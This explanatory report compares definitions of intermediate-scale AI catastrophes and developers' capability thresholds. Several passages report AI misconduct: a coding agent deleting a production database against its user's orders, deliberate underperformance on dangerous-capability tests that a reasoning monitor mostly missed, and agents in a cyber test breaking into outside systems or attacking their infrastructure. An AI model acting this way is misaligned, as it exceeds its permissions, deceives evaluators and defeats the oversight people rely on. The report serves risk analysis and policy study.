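# Capability thresholds for AI-caused catastrophes short of global disaster

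## What counts as an intermediate-scale catastrophe

An intermediate-scale catastrophe causes mass casualties or billions of dollars in losses, but stays within a region or can be contained. Industrial accidents, cyberattacks and hurricanes have all reached this scale without artificial intelligence (AI). Over the past few years, AI companies, legislators and researchers have tried to work out when AI systems could also cause such events, either because someone uses a system as a weapon or because the system itself goes wrong.

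The harms that people attribute to AI range from discrimination and fraud to human extinction. Intermediate-scale catastrophes deserve separate treatment partly because most of the world would survive them, so governments and companies could learn from one before the next. They may also require much less capable AI systems. Poisoning one city's water, for example, is presumably easier than defeating every attempt by humanity to fight back. The capabilities a system would need, and what else would have to be true of the people and machines around it, depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Laws, companies and researchers use very different numbers to define one.

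### Basic terms

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, measure the size of a disaster by its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the event's harm from continuing, which requires both preventing the AI system from doing further damage and halting any process it has already started. For example, switching off a system that has released a virus does not stop the virus from spreading. Persistence does not include the time needed to repair the damage. An explosion that flattens a town in a second has almost no persistence, even though the town may take twenty years to rebuild, because the destruction is over before anyone could intervene.

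A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which people judge that a given kind of harm becomes possible or much easier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs, sets several. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's model Astra has crossed the highest threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

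A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given amount of harm, whatever the AI's abilities. American aviation regulators, for example, want any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. An evaluator can test for a capability in a laboratory, but to estimate a risk she must also know who has the model, what they want, and how good the defences are. The risk may stay low after a model crosses a capability threshold because its developer restricts access to it, or may jump with no change in ability because an operator has connected the model to a power grid.

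That last example depends on permissions, meaning what an AI system is authorized to do with its tools and access. Stix and colleagues base most of their practical advice on permissions, tools and setting because researchers have not agreed which abilities a system needs to escape human control, or how much of each. For misuse, the more useful concept is uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it.

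AI can cause harm through misuse, accident or misalignment. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to do damage. An accident is harm that nobody wanted and the system was not pursuing, as when a controller misreads a faulty sensor. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. These categories can overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study gave its 272 experts one heading for attacks in which a person uses AI as a weapon, and another for dangerous abilities that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The paper acknowledges that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon belongs under both.

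The ability an AI system needs to cause the same number of deaths differs greatly between misuse, accidents and misalignment. A malicious user supplies the motive and often much of the labour, so the system only needs the abilities the user lacks. An accident may require very little ability if someone has put a mediocre system in charge of something dangerous. A misaligned system acting alone has to do everything itself, generally while people try to stop it.

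Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines it in nearly the same words. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of scientists, sets a stricter test, under which a system must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This was a loss of control on a literal reading of the European wording, but not under the stricter test, because the people involved easily regained control.

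A takeover occurs when AI systems seize control and people cannot reverse it. Loss of control is necessary for a takeover but not sufficient. For example, a rogue system might kill thousands of people over a week before people shut it down. Much of the interest in intermediate-scale catastrophes comes from this possibility.

A warning shot is a harmful AI event, short of global disaster, that sharply raises concern about worse ones. Whether an event qualifies depends on the reaction to it, so even a small event can be a warning shot, while a large one may not be if the public blames it on human error. One possible example is the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the breach and early concerns about Astra to OpenAI's decision to tighten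 its safety practices and pause some of its training. OpenAI maintained that the breach was not the only cause, and the presence of other causes usually makes it hard to tell whether a warning shot has had an effect.

### The scales side by side

California and New York have put numerical thresholds for AI catastrophes into law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law on 27 March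 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. New York's legislature had earlier passed a version that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

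In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to satisfy regulators, uses the legal thresholds of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses, and OpenAI acknowledges there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. When it released the newer framework in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

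The Delphi study from the research group MIT FutureTech uses a finer scale, with five levels for each of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. The table includes only its levels for physical harm and financial loss. The table also includes Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control, which have a dollar boundary but no casualty figures.

| Scale | Level | People | Money |
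|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature and New York State Senate | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
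| MIT FutureTech, Delphi scale | Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| | Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| | Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| | Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion and above |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | No figure | Below about $1.4 billion |
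| | Bounded loss of control | No figure | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe |
| | Strict loss of control | Human extinction | Around $550 trillion |

An incident that kills sixty people meets the legal threshold for a catastrophe, but it rates only "substantial" on the Delphi scale, the middle of five levels, and falls far short of OpenAI's "severe harm". If the incident also causes $150 million in damage to buildings, its Delphi rating rises to "severe", because the study's organisers told their experts to go by whichever kind of harm scored highest. The legal classification stays the same, since the deaths alone already met the threshold.

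Sources use the same words for very different amounts of harm, which can mislead anyone comparing them. "Catastrophic" begins at 51 casualties in California and New York legislation and at a million deaths for the Delphi panel, a threshold about 20,000 times as high. "Severe" can mean a hundred deaths or several thousand, depending on the source.

The Delphi scale also has a gap between its "severe" level, which stops at $10 billion, and its "catastrophic" level, which starts at $100 billion. A disaster costing $30 billion has no level on the financial column, so an expert would have to place it by some other harm, or round up or down by instinct. This gap matters because it falls in the middle of the intermediate range. For casualties, the "severe" level is too broad, covering everything from a bad ferry sinking to the death of a large city. If a panellist assigns a 30% chance to "severe"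 harm, readers learn little about which of these she expects.

The scales also imply very different dollar amounts per person. Fifty casualties against $1 billion comes to $20 million each, not far from the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation assigns to a prevented death. OpenAI's figures, if read as 2,000 people and $200 billion, imply $100 million, while the bottom of the Delphi panel's "catastrophic" level implies $100,000. Nobody who wrote these numbers proposed them as prices for a life, but using one label for both kinds of loss treats them as comparable. On the Delphi scale, a purely financial disaster reaches the top level far more easily than a deadly one. Saeri and colleagues warn that their anchors may not be equivalent across harms. For example, they say a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

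OpenAI's casualty threshold has become more specific over time. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* already put economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but described the human toll only as the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

### What the legal definition leaves out

To meet the legal test, an incident must cause enough harm and also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

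The texts from the California Legislature and the New York State Senate both exclude risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model's combination with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under both, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. A stock market crash set off by an AI system could therefore erase a trillion dollars in share value without legally counting as a catastrophe, unless other losses followed.

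These exclusions came more from bargaining than from any theory of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists them among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. New York's revision also loosened the causation requirement. As Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the earlier text would have required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, with the developer's actions a "substantial factor" in it, whereas a material contribution is now enough.

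The exclusion of lawful federal activity matters most here. Suppose the US military uses a frontier model to select targets, the model mistakes a crowded shelter for a barracks, and three hundred civilians die. If the strike was lawful, no catastrophic risk materialised under either statute, whatever the death toll. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal acts or anything that state or foreign governments do. A strike by a foreign army would still usually fall outside the definition, because the definition requires that human oversight be absent, and an officer who reviews and approves each target arguably provides it.

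On its face, the definition also suits hostile conduct much better than ordinary accidents. An autonomous controller that poisons a town through a malfunction has not helped with a weapon or evaded anyone, and a human who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder. It is unclear how a court would apply the law of intent to a machine. The phrase "single incident" also excludes harm spread across many small errors, such as a thousand that kill one patient each.

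Both laws set a lower threshold for reporting than for catastrophe. A loss of control that causes a single death or bodily injury is a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The states may therefore learn of events much less severe than a catastrophe, although these are unlikely to include military operations.

### Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control

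Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to learn what kind of disaster people have in mind when they write about losing control of AI. They kept passages that explained in some causal detail how an AI system could bring about a given outcome, and that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control drawn from policy documents. That left 40 scenarios. They then discarded those whose outcomes were too vague to put a price on, which left 12.

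Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve the breakdown of critical infrastructure, two involve an engineered pandemic, and one each involves large-scale war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. For about half of the scenarios, the researchers found an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest they made their own rough calculation.

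They sorted loss of control into three degrees. A deviation, such as the deleted database, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that is difficult but possible to contain. In one of the 12 scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the machines offline and begin a slow recovery. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the main example.

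The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the US government's 2011 *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, which set $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after inflation) as the threshold for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event. The assessment set a much lower threshold, $100 million, for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The researchers' choice of the highest available figure is defensible, but it means a loss of control that cost $500 million by damaging physical plant would be only a deviation on their scale, although the government would have called it a national-level event.

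To plot the scenarios they converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The figure 5.5 × 10^14 is $550 trillion, their price for human extinction, which by construction scores 100. A loss of one dollar scores 0. The logarithm is there because the scenarios differ in cost by a factor of more than ten thousand, and on an ordinary scale all but the largest would sit in a heap near zero. Since log10(5.5 × 10^14) is about 14.74, the calculation is short:

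- For $1.4 billion, log10 is 9.146, and 100 × 9.146 / 14.74 gives 62.
- For $10 billion, log10 is 10, which gives 68.
- For $100 billion, log10 is 11, which gives 75.

Each tenfold increase in cost adds just under 7 points. The California legislature's $1 billion threshold scores 61, almost the same as Apollo Research's boundary for bounded loss of control, although the two used different approaches.

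The least costly of the 12 scenarios has a cost of about $30 billion, a score of 71. Nothing in the sample scores between 62 and 71 ($1.4 billion to $30 billion), a range that includes a great many real disasters. Stix and colleagues infer from the clustering that writers do not use "loss of control" for small events. That is a fair reading of usage but poor evidence about which events are likely, because people who write scenarios tend to choose dramatic ones, and the requirement for a cost estimate favoured extinction, which is unusually easy to cost, as the researchers note. They also observe that the bounded scenarios mostly resemble what other authors call global catastrophes. Bounded loss of control therefore overlaps with intermediate-scale catastrophe, but it includes larger events and excludes deliberate misuse.

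The axes have a more serious weakness. One measures severity and the other persistence, but the researchers could not find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both. They argue that longer-lasting harm generally costs more, citing blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises, and that the two measures are nearly equivalent for these scenarios. That may be true, but it puts every scenario on the diagonal, so the second axis adds no information. A $10 billion explosion that is over in a minute gets the same score of 75 as a $10 billion infestation of computer networks that defeats every attempt at removal for two years. An emergency planner would want to treat these two events quite differently. The score also doesn't show whether people can contain an event, which is what separates an intermediate-scale catastrophe from something worse.

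Even for severity alone, money is an imperfect measure, because financial losses depend on how rich the victims were. The researchers mention alternatives, such as scoring the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1, but leave them for later work.

### Three disasters without AI

The three real events below make these numbers easier to judge. None involved AI, so the California and New York laws would not apply to them, but we can still check whether each event was severe enough to meet each threshold.

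On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic methyl isocyanate gas over the surrounding city. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, though other estimates run much higher, and official figures put the number of injured above half a million. The confirmed deaths alone are about 75 times the legal threshold. The accident rates as "severe" on the Delphi scale and is one of the few industrial accidents that would meet OpenAI's standard of thousands dead or gravely injured. The plant's owner, Union Carbide, settled for $470 million. With that sum as the economic cost, Apollo Research's formula gives Bhopal a score of 59, which falls below the threshold and makes it a deviation. The settlement doesn't cover the full economic cost, and a proper estimate would surely raise the score. Still, the formula should be used with care, because its classification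 of an event that killed thousands can depend on how the economic cost is calculated.

NotPetya, nearly the reverse case, was destructive software that Russian military hackers spread through a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017. It crippled shipping, pharmaceutical and logistics companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, but nobody has shown that it killed anyone. It scores 68, well within the bounded range and at the edge of the gap in the Delphi scale. The damage was far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. NotPetya appears to pass the legal threshold, but much of the loss was lost business, which a court might not accept as damage to property.

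Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf coast in August 2005. It killed between about 1,400 and 1,800 people, depending on how indirect deaths are counted, and did about $125 billion in damage, or around $200 billion in today's dollars. Because the scoring is logarithmic, adjusting for inflation raises Katrina's score only from 75 to 77. Katrina is close enough to OpenAI's threshold that one could argue it either way. On the Delphi scale, its deaths are "severe" but its cost is "catastrophic", and the higher rating prevails, so Katrina shares the top level with human extinction. The panel's experts could therefore have been thinking of something like a very bad hurricane when they estimated the probability of catastrophic harm.

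### The definition used from here on

From here on, an intermediate-scale catastrophe is an event that causes roughly hundreds to hundreds of thousands of deaths, or at least $1 billion in losses, and that stays regional or can be contained. The legal threshold of 50 casualties is slightly below this range, and incidents just above that threshold are borderline. The upper limit is a million deaths, but there is no upper limit on losses because a disaster in a rich country can cost hundreds of billions of dollars and remain regional. NotPetya spread across many borders but counts because companies were able to clean up their networks and resume business.

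An event can count whatever its cause, including misuse, accident and misalignment. Lawful acts of governments also count, even where the statutes exclude them. An event can also become too large for the category while it is still going on. An engineered disease is an intermediate-scale catastrophe if doctors confine it to one province, but it becomes a global one if it spreads to every continent and cannot be stopped.

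## Capability levels and the harm each is tied to

Leading AI developers tie each capability threshold to a harm they fear and to the safeguards a model above the threshold would need. OpenAI has published a detailed account of how it does this. Its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, crossed the top threshold for cyberattack but not the one for biological weapons.

### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

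OpenAI closely tracks an AI ability only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the ability to harm, the harm must be severe, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI decided that three kinds of ability qualify: those useful for biological and chemical weapons, those useful for cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research and so add to its own abilities.

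In one weapons scenario, a person with basic scientific training uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one of the main bottlenecks for such people today is probably practical laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge scientists gain from experience and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

OpenAI then tests for that skill. Three of its four thresholds are scores that only about one expert in five could beat. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to every question. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper estimate of the model's ability.

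| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct, but only two when they were not. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, the lower of its two levels, and said that studies of people working in laboratories might change its conclusion. It may retire two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models now score so well on them that the results barely show which model is stronger.

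A model's capability level determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply. OpenAI must have strong protections against misuse before it releases a High model, and it must guard the model against theft even during development.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the main obstacle to an attack is something else, such as obtaining materials or keeping the plot secret, a model could pass every test without making an attack much more likely. The scores can also be too low. OpenAI treats them as a lower bound, since better prompting or tools might bring out more ability, and a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the next version, GPT-6.2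 Astra, held back on its biology tests in November. OpenAI's tests found little progress, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

### High and Critical

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capabilities could create unprecedented ones. For biological and chemical weapons, the danger at the High level is that terrorists would attack more often with familiar kinds of weapons. OpenAI does not suggest that each attack would be larger.

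A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new biological agent without human help once it is connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI expects that spreading the ability to create new agents of this severity could cause millions of deaths, with few defences available. That death toll is about a thousand times OpenAI's minimum for severe harm and is beyond the range of an intermediate-scale catastrophe.

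This is the only level for which OpenAI names a death toll of that size. For cyberattack, High means that a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and the expected result is more of the attacks that already happen. A model reaches Critical if it can carry out unaided break-ins like those Astra can manage, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI warns of a "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems, but gives no number of deaths or dollars. So Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity does not mean that OpenAI thinks the model could kill millions of people.

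The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) only partly overlap with OpenAI's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage and one for automated research. The table uses the policy's February 2026 wording.

| Developer and area | Level | What the AI can do | Harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | High | Help a person with basic training make a known weapon | More frequent attacks |
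| | Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological agent unaided | Millions of deaths |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | More of the existing kinds of attack |
| | Critical | Break into many well-protected systems unaided, or devise new kinds of attack | "Catastrophe", with no figure |
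| OpenAI, self-improvement | High | Help as much as a good mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | None directly |
| | Critical | Automate AI research fully | Possible loss of human control |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | Non-novel | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon | "Catastrophic damages", with no figure |
| | Novel | Significantly help expert-backed teams | Damage far beyond COVID-19 |
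| Anthropic, sabotage | One level | Sabotage important work, given extensive access and people's reliance on it | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, automated research | One level | Do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Threats to international security or the balance of power |

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It treats the California definition as a separate legal matter. Its comparison with COVID-19 sets a very high bar, since the World Health Organization attributes about 15 million excess deaths to the pandemic's first two years. A weapon that killed 50,000 people would be a historic disaster but still fall far short of that bar. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to track the threat more closely.

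Anthropic's February table has no threshold for cyberattack, and the revisions it listed up to May did not add one. The two companies also approach autonomy differently. OpenAI studies whether models can carry out long tasks without direction, or copy themselves and resist shutdown, but has not set High and Critical levels for either ability. Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires only "moderate" autonomy and skill at deception, along with extensive access.

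Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quotes an early one for biology, which a model would reach if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, but it started from much the same concern as the other two companies, that an amateur could develop a known weapon.

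### Which models have reached which level

OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first rated Critical, GPT-6 Astra, in September. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, and GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that is rated High for self-improvement. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, is also rated Critical for cybersecurity.

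The evidence for Astra's cybersecurity rating is fairly strong. It got a perfect score on a public test built from 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that memorization had helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further tests by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

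No OpenAI model has reached Critical for biology. Astra fell short on all four tests for that level, which mostly involve predicting how changes to proteins or viruses affect their function. It scored 0.40 out of 1 on one test, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It admits that such lines are hard to draw, so another panel might have chosen a different one. The company is preparing for a model that crosses the threshold, according to the November system card, which thezvi quotes.

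Anthropic has used its third-level safeguards against chemical and biological misuse since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It adopted them as a precaution, without concluding that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

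A rating can have less effect than the written policy suggests. Under its framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules, let other work continue, and released the model less than four weeks later. By then, OpenAI had judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough. That judgment may be right, but OpenAI also wrote the standard and built the safeguards it was judging.

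### Why the same skill can cause a local or a global disaster

The laboratory skills in OpenAI's tests would help someone make a weapon that kills a dozen people or one that kills a million. The harm after a weapon is released depends largely on the weapon itself.

A toxic gas does most of its harm near the source. It thins out as it spreads and does not reproduce, so the quantity released limits the number of victims. That limit can be high, as at Bhopal, where some 40 tonnes escaped next to a crowded city, but the deaths stayed in and around that city. The limit is usually much lower. Although the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. OpenAI concentrates on testing for biological weapons because it considers them potentially more severe, and uses the results as a proxy for chemical weapons too.

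A cyberattack can spread across the world in minutes, but only to machines that have the flaw it exploits, and much of the damage stops once people repair or rebuild those machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, nearly all of which were running again within two weeks. This was an accident, but it shows how far a failure can spread through shared software and how quickly people can recover. Recovery takes much longer if an attack wrecks physical equipment, such as large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace.

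Models like Astra weaken the first of these limits. An attacker who can find new flaws in many products no longer needs all the victims to use the same product. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws sooner, and it is hard to say which side will gain more.

If each person infected with a transmissible disease infects R others on average, one case leads to R new cases, then R², then R³. When R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases for every person infected at the start, which is five cases if R is 0.8. When R is 2, the tenth round of infections contains about 1,000 new cases and the twentieth about a million, unless immunity, vaccines or changes in behaviour bring R down. One disease might therefore kill a few hundred people and another millions, even if the two are about equally hard to produce and equally deadly to each patient.

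OpenAI's Critical level does not fully separate global disasters from regional ones. Its benchmark is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top category of agents, which OpenAI describes as deadly and easy to transmit. That category includes smallpox, but also anthrax and botulism, which do not normally pass from person to person. A new agent comparable to anthrax would arguably meet the threshold's wording but cause only a regional disaster.

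### Tripwires

By late 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published thresholds, with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposed some principles for choosing them. He called the thresholds "tripwires" because they would trigger an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain ability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model.

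Karnofsky wanted a tripwire to meet five criteria:

- A plausible account exists of how the ability would endanger society.
- The protections needed are difficult enough to require planning ahead.
- Without them, the potential damage is very high.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might arrive fairly soon.

For the third criterion, he looked for threats with a "nontrivial" chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" chance of causing more than $10 billion. He did not give percentages for these words. If they meant 1% and 10%, the expected loss would be $1 billion in both cases. NotPetya would have met the $10 billion threshold, as would many intermediate-scale catastrophes. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is higher, starting at hundreds of billions of dollars.

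The damage also had to remain likely after society reacted. Karnofsky thought that an AI system good at fraud might fail this test, because banks would notice the early cases and improve their defences before losses grew too large. Two of his six candidates concerned chemical and biological weapons, two concerned cyberattacks, and the other two were much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. OpenAI later removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, to handle it through rules on model behaviour and product use.

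Karnofsky's most demanding proposal was the "limit eval", the hardest test that a developer could run in practice. For weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task that is as difficult as making a weapon. A model that failed would be reassuringly weak. If it passed, Karnofsky argued, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous ability. OpenAI's four laboratory tests consist of written questions and are much easier to run, although the company also draws on earlier studies of people working in laboratories.

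If-then commitments still exist, but in a weaker form. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development. This is somewhat persuasive, but any company could make the same argument at any time, and if-then commitments are most valuable when competitors are pressing ahead.

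Some developers are now legally required to publish frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that under California's SB 53 a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers some reason to keep their commitments vague.

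### Capability as a proxy for risk

Stelling and colleagues, of the AI safety group SaferAI, treat a capability threshold as a stand-in for the probability and severity of harm. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a company is supposed to decide how much risk it will accept and then choose indicators to show whether it is within that limit. The researchers scored 12 AI companies' frameworks, all older than Anthropic's rewrite, against 65 criteria drawn from such practices. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Unless a company states this, outsiders cannot tell whether its thresholds are too high or too low.

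Stix and colleagues consider a system's deployment context and affordances as well as its permissions. The deployment context is the system's job and the surroundings in which it does that job. Affordances are the means of acting that those surroundings offer, such as a connection to a pump or a bank account. If a city puts a simple program in charge of water treatment, the treatment plant is the deployment context, the connection to the chlorine pump is an affordance, and the authority to change the dose without asking an engineer is a permission. If a sensor fails and the program keeps raising the dose, it could injure thousands of people even though it is no more intelligent than a thermostat.

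In a similar case from aviation, flight-control software called MCAS on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high, and it could do so repeatedly. False readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The software wasn't AI in any modern sense, but either crash alone would have exceeded the 50 casualties in the California and New York definitions if those laws had applied to such software.

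There is therefore no single minimum capability for an intermediate-scale catastrophe. Stix and colleagues do not address capability thresholds or draw this conclusion, but their account strongly implies it. The ability required depends on how much authority people give the system and how many safeguards stand between its errors and the public. For that reason, Stix and colleagues advise operators to give a system only the permissions its task requires and to check whether its failure could spread to other systems.

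Developers partly concede this point in their own policies. Anthropic's table is headed "capability or usage threshold", and its sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on a system as well as what it can do. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical "with the right tools and access", and gives only approved users its most advanced cybersecurity functions. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face also happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its rewrite of the framework would better reflect the environments in which models operate. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was judging its protections against each model's "capabilities and access" at every stage from training to release.

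It still makes sense to begin with capability because a developer can test a model's abilities before release, when it does not yet know who will use the model or what they will connect to it. If-then commitments also give companies time to prepare protections that may take years to build, and Karnofsky argues that waiting for a thorough analysis of every risk could leave companies without protections when they need them. Anyone who steals a model can ignore the permissions its developer set, so only the model's abilities will limit what they can do with it.

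People also don't fully control what a model can access. During the Hugging Face breach, AI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test compromised another company's systems. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a High rating, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while OpenAI recorded no attempts by Astra. A model that is good at breaking into computers might gain access that nobody gave it, so a list of its permissions gives a poor idea of what it could reach, and the developer also has to know its abilities.

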